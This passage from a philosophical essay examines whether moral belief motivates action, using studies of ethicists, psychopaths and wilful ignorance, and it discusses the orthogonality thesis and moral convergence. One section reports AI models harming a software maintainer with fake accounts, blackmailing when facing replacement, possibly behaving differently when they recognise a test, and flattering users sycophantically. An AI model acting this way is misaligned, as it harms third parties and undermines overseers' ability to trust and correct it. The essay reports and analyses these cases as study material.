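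Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in each group contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. Of the students who had studied meat, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

This is good evidence that moral teaching can change what people do, and it comes from receipts rather than from students' own reports. But the researchers could not tell which part of the teaching worked. The argument may have changed some students' beliefs, which then motivated them, or the video may have upset them without changing any beliefs. They may also have worried about what their classmates would think.

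The results for students and professors are compatible. A drop of seven percentage points matters if you care about animals, but most of the students' meat-eating continued, and a survey of a few hundred professors could easily miss an effect of that size. The experiment's result also does not depend on the students having learned a moral truth, since an equally skilful class in favour of eating meat might have pushed purchases the other way.

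### What people say about those who don't care

Internalists and externalists both claim that ordinary usage supports them, and Nichols's survey of laypeople was among the first attempts to test this. He described a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care, and asked people whether the man really understands that it is wrong. Most said he does, as externalists would expect.

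Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund (2013) also found little support for the best-known versions of internalism. But when Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues tried to repeat Nichols's study in *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* (2015), they got quite different answers. People were more willing to say that an unmoved person *understands* that something is wrong than that he *believes* it is. The researchers concluded that most people probably do think moral belief involves motivation, at least in some sense.

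Perhaps "understands that hurting people is wrong" can mean little more than "knows what the rule is". In any case, these surveys measure how people use words, so they help settle whether we should say the psychopath has a moral belief, but not whether he will hurt anyone.

People seem less cautious about machines. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In two of them, people first rated an AI system similar to current ones, then read that a breakthrough had rapidly made it more intelligent. They then rated it as more moral, although the description of the breakthrough didn't mention the system's morals. Across the studies, people inferred that a more intelligent machine would be both better at moral reasoning and more *motivated* to act morally.

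Inferring that a more intelligent AI will agree more with human moral views conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Myers and Everett accept that among current AI systems, the more capable ones tend to agree more with human moral views. They attribute this mostly to how developers train the systems, so people may be roughly right about today's systems for the wrong reason. The participants also rated more intelligent systems as more dangerous, so greater intelligence did not simply reassure them.

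### Models that call an act harmful and do it anyway

AI models can describe ordinary morality in detail, which makes it easy to compare their stated views with their behaviour. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model made by Anthropic attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It replayed the situation many times for its October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about attacking, it often said this would be harmful.

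The question may not have come up in the model's reasoning during the task, just as a person who can give a sensible answer about speeding may never think of it when late for work. But such an oversight does not explain every case. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies where they faced being replaced or had goals that conflicted with the company's. Some of the models resorted to blackmail, in some cases just after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical.

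Newer Anthropic models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but their outputs also mentioned more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. In Batson's coin-tossing experiment, people became fairer when they sat in front of a mirror, but we would not conclude that the mirror had made them care more about fairness.

Such gaps also appear in much less dramatic settings. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen and colleagues asked models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed those values or went against them, across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The models' choices matched their stated values imperfectly, and the match varied a lot between models and situations. Because the "actions" were also just written answers, the study is clearer evidence of inconsistency than of a failure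 to act.

### Whether a model makes moral judgements

A model's verdict may not be a moral judgement at all. Models learned moral words from human writing, much as the residents of Amoralsville learned them from our radio signals. Someone who doubts that those residents make moral judgements may also doubt that models do.

In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich defends internalism with an example. Albert reliably applies the word "sofa" to sofas, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if anyone sat on them. He picks out the right things without understanding what a sofa is. Bromwich argues that an amoralist might similarly apply the word "wrong" to wrong acts without understanding wrongness. If so, a model's accurate verdicts do not prove that it understands them.

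Albert reveals his misunderstanding as soon as he explains what he thinks sofas are for. A model, however, can usually explain why an attack would be wrong, mention the people it would hurt, and apply the same considerations to a new case. If we say that the model still lacks understanding, we need to say what is missing. An internalist may answer that it lacks motivation, in which case the model's attack is not a counterexample to internalism.

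*Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* argues that someone can make moral judgements without being a moral agent, meaning someone who can be responsible for what they do. Its example is people who cannot imagine themselves in the past or future. They may be unable to plan their lives well enough to count as moral agents, but it is implausible that they therefore make no moral judgements. By the same reasoning, a model would not have to be responsible for its actions to judge them, though it might fail to make judgements for some other reason, such as having no beliefs.

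These models may also have some moral motivation. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and they often do refuse, so something in them steers their behaviour towards their stated views. The model in the institute's test may have had a tendency to avoid harm but a stronger tendency to finish the task. If the tendency to avoid harm counts as motivation, the model resembles the ethicist who thinks eating meat is wrong but still eats it.

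## The argument from moral realism to a good far future

None of the psychopaths, patients or professors in these studies was vastly more intelligent than other people. Some people expect a mind that intelligent to behave quite differently. It could think about ethics for longer and more clearly than any human has, and they expect it would come to want whatever it found to be right.

A post on an online forum, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, gives the argument in roughly these six steps:

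1. There are true facts about morality.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs.
3. They therefore tend to have more true moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain an agent's final goals, which are the things it wants for their own sake.
5. Superintelligent agents, which far surpass humans at almost every kind of thinking, will therefore probably have final goals that fit their mostly true moral beliefs.
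6. So superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

The argument is about what intelligent minds tend to be like, so a few brilliant villains would not refute it. If moral realism is true, the steps from intelligence to moral knowledge are fairly plausible. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023) that a mind capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and that it would be strange if such a mind could discover mathematical facts but not moral ones.

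The step from moral beliefs to goals is harder to defend. Bentham's Bulldog supports it with Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. If he were fully rational, he would presumably see that the day of the week makes no difference and start to care about his future Tuesdays. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a brilliant mind that wanted only to make paperclips would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

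But Parfit's man already cares about pain on the other six days, and on Tuesdays once they arrive, so reflection only has to extend that concern to future Tuesdays. A mind that had only ever wanted paperclips would have no such concern to extend.

As Dung explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may have a common root. If so, moral sensitivity could be hard to remove from a highly intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. Railton draws partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Psychopaths are often imprudent, which fits his idea, but researchers find many of their subjects in prison, where imprudent people are more likely to end up.

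*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects an absolute separation between intelligence and values as unrealistic. It points out that classical decision theory assumes an agent's knowledge and values are independent. That assumption is not evidence about real minds. Even if intelligence always came with values of some kind, they might not be good ones. For example, animals that became clever by hunting together might well love hunting.

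### Three conditions that must all hold

Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that moral truth would make every sufficiently intelligent agent good only if three conditions all hold: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act accordingly. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The third condition is much stronger than simple internalism, which requires only *some* motivation.

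Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.65 probability that moral realism is true. She thinks that if it is, there is a 0.8 probability that intelligent agents can learn the moral truth, and that if they can, there is a 0.3 probability that knowing it would make them act on it. Her probability that all three conditions hold is then

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.156,

or about 16%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show which doubts matter most. If she became certain of realism and changed nothing else, the result would rise only to 24%. If she instead became certain that moral knowledge compels action, it would rise to 52%.

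Expert surveys are a poor basis for such numbers. Among the metaethicists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, Dung reports, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41.18% towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism. Multiplying the shares for realism and internalism gives about 27%, but the share of experts who lean towards a view is not the probability that it is true. Dung also notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the product is not even a reliable estimate of the share who hold both views. In a group of 100 philosophers with 65 realists and 41 internalists, as few as six or as many as 41 could be both.

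The survey questions also don't match Häggström's conditions. Many internalists think only that moral judgements motivate people slightly, or that they motivate people who are rational, and the survey did not ask whether we can know moral truths. We would have to estimate how likely each condition is given the others, and nobody has surveyed that.

A confident moral realist can still be undecided about the orthogonality thesis. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and that of the orthogonality thesis at nearly 50%.

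### Whether intelligence limits an agent's goals

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who proposed the orthogonality thesis, imagines a superintelligence that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including us, into paperclips. The example illustrates how independent an agent's goals can be of its intelligence.

A weak form of the thesis is only that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. A stronger form is that high intelligence is almost no evidence of what an agent wants. The six-step argument challenges only the stronger form, as its author accepts. Bostrom also does not need to assume Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Moral beliefs might motivate the paperclip maximiser to some degree, but its desire for paperclips could be strong enough to override that motivation.

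In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goals one has, and Müller and Cannon accept that it can be combined with any goal. General intelligence also includes the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

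Müller and Cannon then imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about superintelligence suppose that such a program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances of winning. They apparently also suppose that it could not work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the program could do the first kind of thinking but not the second.

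Häggström answers that the program could consider that thought and reject it. To decide whether to exchange one goal for another, an agent needs some standard for comparing them, and it will use the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to. It would nearly always keep its present goal, but it would switch if a more powerful AI offered it 100 quadrillion paperclips to change its mind and threatened to destroy it if it refused.

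Häggström admits that this reply is partly circular. It assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

The reply also works best for an agent with one clear goal. Häggström thinks people often don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and that this is partly why we try out different purposes and are so easily influenced. A civilization descended from creatures like us might be just as unsure of its goals. Müller and Cannon observe that humans reflect on their goals and revise them. This gives us more hope for such a civilization than for a paperclip maximiser, though people with unsettled goals can take up bad ones as easily as good ones.

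Dung has a simpler answer to Müller and Cannon. The orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and have no wish to act on their conclusions. It might be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them.

Dung gives Railton the same answer, but it is less convincing against him. If being responsive to someone's pain includes being inclined to relieve it, Railton is already talking about motivation. Whether minds can become highly intelligent without acquiring that inclination then depends on how they learn.

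Dung has some evidence about this from reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a measure of success, called the reward, and train a system to obtain as much of it as possible. The method works for very different rewards, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems learned to move in circles endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing the game as its designers intended. They were highly skilled, but their skill did not lead them to anything more worthwhile. Dung leaves open whether developers could produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence by training it on an arbitrary reward.

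### Whether internalism closes the gap

Dung argues that internalism, even if it is true, should not reassure us that a superintelligence would be moved by what is right. Internalism is a claim about when a state counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction that clever agents will have such states. If a superintelligence told us that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

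Internalism therefore strengthens the step from moral beliefs to motivation only by weakening the step from intelligence to moral beliefs. This is true of both the six-step argument and the chain from moral facts to a good future.

Dung's reply does not refute the bolder internalists who think that moral beliefs *cause* desires in any mind that holds them. But they need a way to tell who holds a moral belief without first checking for the desire, or their claim will again be true by definition. They might say that people believe an act is wrong if they can explain why it is wrong, apply the same considerations to new cases and sincerely defend the conclusion. Many of the ethicists who condemn eating meat but still eat it would pass that test, so the desire is often too weak to change what people do. And we have no evidence about minds very different from ours.

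Others claim a rational link instead. Conditional internalism is the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates agents who meet some condition, such as being rational. The forum post offers two versions of this in support of its step from beliefs to goals:

- An ideally rational agent who judges something wrong has a decisive reason not to adopt it as a goal.
- A sufficiently rational agent who believes something is wrong has some motivation not to do it, though other motives may outweigh this.

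The first version concerns reasons, so it leads to good behaviour only if the agent responds to the reasons it has. The second concerns motivation, but as with the Daleks, a lot depends on what "rational" means. A superintelligence will be good at achieving its goals, but we need some reason to think it would also care about what is right.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks skill at reasoning is general. We can imagine a brilliant mind that reasons well about everything except evolution, which it thinks is false, but we would not expect to meet one. This is a good reason to expect an intelligent mind to have true beliefs about morality, but a weaker reason to expect it to act on them. An agent that wants to make paperclips has an incentive to correct false beliefs about biology, because they will lead to mistakes that leave it with fewer paperclips. But it need not end up with fewer by ignoring what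 it knows is right.

One commenter on the forum post distinguishes three things: believing that some objectively privileged system forbids an act, believing that the act is wrong, and deciding not to do it. Another accepts that intelligence may tend to bring moral knowledge, but points out that an AI might be able to disempower humanity long before it is intelligent enough to discover moral truths and adopt them as goals.

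Recent work on metaethics and AI runs into the same difficulty. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that if moral truths are like mathematical ones, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems will come to share moral values. She also points out that moral laws differ from physical laws because an agent can recognise an obligation and break it. Yet she then says that if realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent *will* follow the objective values. This does not follow if such agents are free to do wrong.

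Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, thinks that if there are discoverable moral facts, superintelligent systems would be much more likely than humans to discover them and act on them. But Lu is discussing AI systems that have an ethics of their own, which requires, among other things, that they intend to do what is right. The optimistic argument cannot assume that a superintelligence would have this intention, because that is part of what it was meant to establish.

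### Agreement without motivation, and motivation without agreement

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, while all paths end in the same place if the Tall Order is true. There could also be a limited number of endpoints, with the one an agent reaches depending on its starting goals.

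William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss a similar question about people in Forethought's essay on convergence. MacAskill had earlier used the term FAM-convergence, for fully accurate, motivational convergence. The essay instead uses WAM-convergence, which explicitly requires the correct view to be widespread among people with power but doesn't require it to be *fully* accurate.

It would still have to be very accurate, because the essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. People might reach one of these futures by aiming for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but there are plenty of aeroplanes because people set out to build them. So the question is whether most people with power would aim at the same, correct target.

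People already agree on the value of things like health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters can both support curing diseases. They may disagree sharply once technology lets them create lives designed for pleasure or for satisfied preferences.

Forethought also compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres must still be close, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. In a simple mathematical version, Forethought models each person's views as a random walk on a plane. The expected distance between their views then grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart.

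A moral realist hopes that good arguments steadily pull everyone towards the truth, which this model leaves out. With such a pull, people's views could drift a little and still end up close together. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that realism makes shared beliefs more likely, and overall they think WAM-convergence is more likely if realism is true.

But they also think realism probably widens the gap between what morality requires and what people want. If moral truth does not depend on us, nothing guarantees it will be close to our present preferences, and it could seem weird or even alien. Häggström gives an example from Bostrom. If the best thing to do were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might have strong moral reasons to convert all the matter it could, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for ourselves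 and giving up the other galaxies. Few people would want to give up more than that, even if they accepted the moral argument for it.

This worry applies most clearly to robust realism. On Railton's view, moral facts depend on people's interests, so the moral truth is less likely to be completely alien, although it could still require a lot from those with the most to lose.

If externalism is true, everyone could accept the correct morality without changing how they act. Forethought suggests that we may already do something like this when we decide that we ought to give to charity but don't give. If internalism is true, shared moral beliefs are more likely to motivate people, but people may then prefer not to acquire them.

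If there is no objective moral truth, motivation is less of a problem, but accurate convergence is harder to expect. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it, so there is no gap between what is best and what you want. But convergence would be "accurate" only if everyone came to share *your* preferences. Other people want different things, and each cares especially about avoiding their own starvation.

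A more sophisticated subjectivist can define what is best as what you would want after ideal reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would make people's views converge either. Two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also have to reflect in similar ways, for example by giving similar weight to their first intuitions and to simple theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare converging without an objective standard to picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

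Some readers replied that after reflection they would want other people, especially people like them, to get what those people want. Forethought answers that we would all probably have changed enormously by then. It compares such readers to a six-year-old who is sure she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

Another possible route to agreement is modesty. If everyone knew that everyone else had reasoned just as carefully, they might all defer to the majority view and so agree on how to act, even if their intuitions differed. But a majority can be wrong, and ideologies whose followers seek converts and forbid rival views may spread more easily than tolerant ones. Under anti-realism, it is also unclear why someone should treat other people's intuitions as evidence about what matters.

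### The 5 to 10% estimate

In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill says his best guess is that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5 to 10% of what it could be. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1%. He raised his estimate closer to 10% after hearing some of the arguments that went into the essay, then lowered it slightly after studying them further.

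This is an expected value, an average over the ways things might go, weighted by how likely they are, and not the probability of moral convergence. A future certain to achieve 7% of the possible value would have the same expected value as a 7% chance of the best possible future and a 93% chance of a worthless one. MacAskill's optimism also comes mostly from the prospect that a minority with accurate moral views could trade with everyone else, rather than from the hope that nearly everyone will come to agree.

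His estimate excludes s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), an exclusion he calls a big caveat. It also depends on the target being narrow, so someone who thinks many different futures would be nearly as good as possible should give a higher figure. A low percentage need not mean a bleak future, because Forethought notes that a world could be vastly better than ours and still achieve only a fraction of what was possible.

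MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three possibilities: hardly anyone converges, humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, or many humans, aliens and AI systems all converge. They think the second is the least likely, though people often believe it. If our shared preferences are too vague to make humans converge, something about the world itself would have to do so, such as the strength of the arguments or the way good experiences feel. That would presumably influence other minds too.

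MacAskill and Moorhouse also think we should act mostly as if convergence is broad, because we could then do more good. Suppose hardly anyone converges and you hold a billionth of the world's power. Even if you became 100 times as powerful, you would raise the value of the future by less than a millionth of what you could achieve with total power. If convergence is broad and a surviving civilization can expect to achieve 10% of the possible value, you could do more by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000, since 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001. They think a person who devoted their life to this could raise the chance by more than that.

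At most, this is a reason to plan for broad convergence, not to expect it. The two millionths are also fractions of different totals, so the comparison works only if the best possible future matters about as much in both cases. MacAskill thinks the best possible future would matter more to him if convergence were broad, but the essay describes this as a much more debatable reason.

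## Why agents moved by moral truth might avoid it or be outcompeted

Even if moral knowledge moves everyone who has it, people still have to acquire it, and its power to move them gives them a reason not to. An amoralist can safely read any book on ethics, since nothing in it will change what he does. But if Ruth expects a good argument about famine to make her give money away, she may avoid hearing it.

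MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could prevent WAM-convergence even if internalism is true. We may already do something similar when we are reluctant to hear a lecture about how much we should give to charity. Forethought also gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after many years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify caring more about your partner than about anyone else, and would spend the money differently. But you probably wouldn't let that more reflective self choose the present.

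Ruth can avoid a moral truth without knowing what it is, if she suspects what it would require of her. She can also avoid it while appearing to look for it. Forethought points out that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. A civilization could likewise ask brilliant advisers how best to serve its religion and never ask whether the religion is true.

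A de dicto desire to do good gives people a motive to find out what is good instead of avoiding the question. But most people who have this desire also want other things, and they have to decide whether to investigate before they know what they will find.

### Choosing not to know

Behavioural economists have studied similar avoidance, which they call wilful ignorance. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang asked participants to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Taking $6 left an anonymous stranger with $1, while taking $5 gave the stranger $5 as well. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% of participants gave up the extra dollar.

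Other participants faced the same choice without knowing how it would affect the stranger. There was an even chance that the stranger's payoffs were the other way round, so that taking $6 would be better for both of them. They could find out by clicking a button, which cost nothing. But 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. Of the participants who clicked and learned that taking the $6 would be worse for the stranger, 25% took it.

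*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, with 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. Forty percent of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it.

Results vary widely around these averages. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant across 14 studies, and that some experiments found no effect. The rate depends heavily on what people have to do to stay ignorant. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) found that 45% stayed ignorant when they had to click to become informed, 25% when they had to click either way, and only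 3% when they had to click to remain ignorant.

People sometimes stay ignorant for reasons other than wanting an excuse to be selfish. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) asked some participants to divide money between two strangers, so the participants had nothing to gain. Many still didn't look at the information. From four studies with 4,626 participants, Exley and Kessler estimated that people's concern for their image, including their self-image, explained at most 19 to 34% of the avoidance in the original experiment.

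A later experiment followed the same 878 people through several choices. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) report that 22.5% stayed ignorant when dividing money between themselves and a charity, and 20.4% when dividing it between two charities. Of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, only about a fifth behaved as if they wanted an excuse. These people looked at the information when their own money was not at stake, and were generous when they could not avoid seeing it. Others seemed inattentive, or reluctant to make difficult trade-offs.

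Even so, some people do avoid information strategically. Grossman and van der Weele (2013) found that many people looked at the information only after making their decision, and that some would pay to remain ignorant. Laziness doesn't explain either result. *Deliberate Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, a study of food choices in a laboratory and in university canteens, found that people who avoided information about intensive farming were particularly responsive when they received it. We would expect this if they had avoided the information because it would move them. But the effect on their behaviour had disappeared after two weeks.

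### From facts about consequences to moral principles

These experiments concern facts about consequences, whereas people who avoided moral truth would be avoiding the principle itself. Dana's participants presumably already thought it unfair to gain one dollar by costing someone else four, and they avoided finding out whether they would be doing that. Serra Garcia and Szech (2019) mention art collectors and museum managers who ignore the origins of works that may have been stolen. These collectors already know that buying stolen art is wrong.

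Spiekermann calls facts about the situation "action-facts" and facts about which norms apply "norm-facts". He describes experiments in which people's beliefs about norms also shifted towards their own interests. In one, by James Konow, two people each stuffed ten envelopes, but one was arbitrarily paid more per envelope. The higher-paid person then divided their joint earnings and kept 59% on average.

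Next, Konow asked the people who had divided the money to divide money between two strangers in the same positions. They had nothing to gain, but they still tended to favour the higher-paid stranger. People who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally. Some of those who had taken more than half seem to have persuaded themselves that this was fair.

People also seem to like hearing that they have done nothing wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model, and randomly assigned some of them to a model that readily endorsed what they had done. These people were surer they had been in the right, and less willing to apologise or make amends, than people who talked to a less agreeable model. They also rated the model's answers more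 highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But they did not choose their model, so the study does not show that they would have refused to hear criticism.

Self-interest can therefore distort beliefs about what is right, but these studies don't show anyone turning down a chance to learn a new moral principle. People might be even more reluctant to learn a principle than to click a button, because a principle would apply to every later decision, not just one. But Dana's participants could stay ignorant by doing nothing, and a principle that schools taught and neighbours discussed would be much harder to miss. Grossman's results suggest few people would go out of their way to avoid it.

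Avoidance may therefore threaten the discovery of moral truths more than their spread. A truth stays undiscovered until somebody decides to look for it, and people who expect that acting on it would require sacrifices may not support the search. Stressing the moral importance of the search might not help. Vu suggests that moralistic language threatens people's self-image and so encourages wilful ignorance, though researchers have yet to test this systematically.

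### When doing what is right slows growth

Suppose a group does learn a moral truth and acts on it at some cost. It might close profitable farms, for example, or give strangers money that its rivals would spend on new factories.

Consider two lineages that start with equal resources and pass on their way of life to their descendants. One grows at 3% a year. The other grows at 2%, because it does what is right. After *t* years, the slower lineage's share of the total is

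1 / (1 + (1.03/1.02)^*t*).

After 100 years, the slower lineage has about 27% of the total. After 500 years, it has less than 0.8%, because the faster lineage is about 131 times as large. This happens even though nobody has attacked the slower lineage or changed its members' minds, and it has grown to about 20,000 times its original size. A head start would only delay the result. If the slower lineage had begun with 99% of the total, it would still have fallen below 1% after about 940 years.

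The example assumes that neither lineage converts the other. If about 1% of the faster lineage joined the slower one each year, the faster one would lose its advantage. But people avoiding a moral truth will be hard to convert. The example also assumes that growth continues for centuries. If both lineages soon reached physical limits, or agreed to fix their shares, the slower one would keep a much larger share.

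This kind of selection depends only on what the lineages do. Suppose two more lineages both grow at 3%, one that has never discovered the moral truth and one that knows it but has stopped caring. They will gain on the slower lineage equally fast. Competition could therefore produce a civilization that does not know what is right, or one that knows but does not act on it.

Agents might avoid moral knowledge, or they might keep it and lose the motive to act on it. Which we should expect depends on whether the knowledge has other uses. If acquiring it takes years of study, ignorance has a small advantage. If it helps people deal with others who care about morality, as it helps Hume's Knave, they may do better by keeping it and losing only the motive.

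Forethought counts such evolutionary forces among the things that could prevent a good future even if people agreed about ethics. Nearly everyone could be motivated by the same moral view and still collectively fail to achieve what it recommends. For instance, the members of each lineage might want to do what is right but fear falling behind other lineages.

### Whether patience favours altruists

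Moral motives might also help a lineage grow. In a blog post quoted in *Are selection forces selecting for or against altruism*, Paul Christiano argues that natural selection favours patience. He thinks that if selection works efficiently, the people who most influence the world in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then.

Forethought suggests that people who care about everyone, including future people, have more reason to save than people who want to enjoy their money now, and may also choose to have more children. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year on it, but the impartial one spends 2% of its wealth each year and the selfish one spends 3%. The impartial lineage's wealth will then grow at 3% a year and the selfish lineage's at 2%, so after 500 years the selfish lineage will have less than 1% of their combined wealth.

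*Should we expect the future to be good* replies that Christiano presumably assumes the present generation's values guide the creation of the next. If competition shapes the next generation instead, caring about the future may not be enough to influence it.

A bigger problem is that selection would favor saving regardless of motive. A family that wanted only to own as many galaxies as possible could save as patiently as any altruist, and so could the followers of a misguided ideology. The family might even do better in the long run, because altruists save in order to spend the money on others eventually, and when they do, a rival who keeps saving will gain on them.

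Patience might also have too little time to make much difference, since a small difference in growth will hardly matter if people make the most important decisions soon and those decisions last. Patience could also be a moral mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that it might be right to discount future value, in which case selection would favour people who were wrong about this. For example, if Ruth ought to feed people who are starving now, she should not invest the money for her descendants.

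### What moral judgement evolved to do

If Bedke is right, competition helped to produce moral motives, which is another reason to doubt that it would remove them. He uses a theory of biological purposes on which the purpose of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood led hearts to survive and spread. He argues that moral judgements similarly have the purpose of motivating people to act on them.

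He draws on evolutionary models in which cooperative habits, such as keeping promises and helping others, can spread even though cheats take advantage of them, if people who have these habits deal with one another often enough. Moral judgements would have helped to spread such habits only if they motivated people, rather than just classifying acts as right or wrong. On this view, an amoralist's judgement is still a moral judgement, but it is defective, like a heart that fails to pump. The judgements in Amoralsville, by contrast, never had the purpose of motivating people.

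If Bedke is right, a lineage that lost its moral motives might grow more slowly, because its members could no longer rely on one another. This is a good reason not to assume that morality is always a burden. But Bedke explains moral motives by the behaviour they produced, and this explanation works equally well whether the judgements behind them were true or false. For example, a rule of being loyal to one's own group and robbing everyone else might also have spread.

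Bedke also thinks the mechanism can motivate people to act on moral convictions unrelated to its original purpose. This would explain why people with very different moral views, including false ones, tend to feel moved by their own views.

Motives that spread because they were useful would do little for anyone too weak to resist, and the same is true of moral progress on Railton's account. Forethought says that humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and that this seems to be a moral catastrophe if chickens feel pain and fear, as they appear to. Chickens cannot organise or go on strike, and a lineage that stopped killing them could expect nothing in return.

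## Comparing a knowing but unmoved civilization with an ignorant one

Suppose two civilizations kill the same number of chickens in the same way. Everyone in the first knows that this is wrong but does not mind, while no one in the second has ever found this out. Internalists may want another word for what the first civilization has, but we can call it knowledge here.

To see what difference moral knowledge makes, we have to compare two civilizations that are otherwise the same, including in what their people care about. We tend to imagine ignorant people as well-meaning and knowing ones as cynical, so if we prefer the ignorant civilization, we may prefer it only for its good intentions.

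### When learning something changes what happens

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) identifies forerunners of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

If you look at the evidence before choosing, you can pick the best option given what you find, and you can still do what you would have done without it. On average, then, looking first cannot leave you worse off by your own standards. It leaves you better off only if it might change your choice, so a weather forecast doesn't help someone who carries an umbrella every day regardless.

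Suppose a civilization must choose between three projects. Project A is worth 10 to the civilization and is morally neutral. Projects B and C are each worth 9 to it, but one has a moral value of +100 and the other −100, and each is equally likely to be the good one. For instance, B might fill a barren planet with simple living things, and C might sterilize a planet that already has them. The civilization knows exactly what both projects would do, but it may not know whether that kind of life is worth having.

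The civilization picks whichever project has the highest total of

its own payoff + *w* × moral value,

where *w* is the weight it gives to morality. If *w* is zero, it is unmoved.

To an ignorant civilization, the possible moral gain and loss from B cancel out, so B is worth 9 whatever *w* is. The same goes for C. The civilization therefore always picks A, and the moral result is 0.

A knowing civilization can tell the good project from the bad one. It values the good project at 9 + 100*w*, which is more than 10 if *w* is above 0.01, and the bad project at 9 − 100*w*, which is more than 10 if *w* is below −0.01.

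| Weight given to morality | Moral result if ignorant | Moral result if knowing |
|---|---|---|
| *w* above 0.01 | 0 | +100 |
| *w* between −0.01 and 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| *w* below −0.01 | 0 | −100 |

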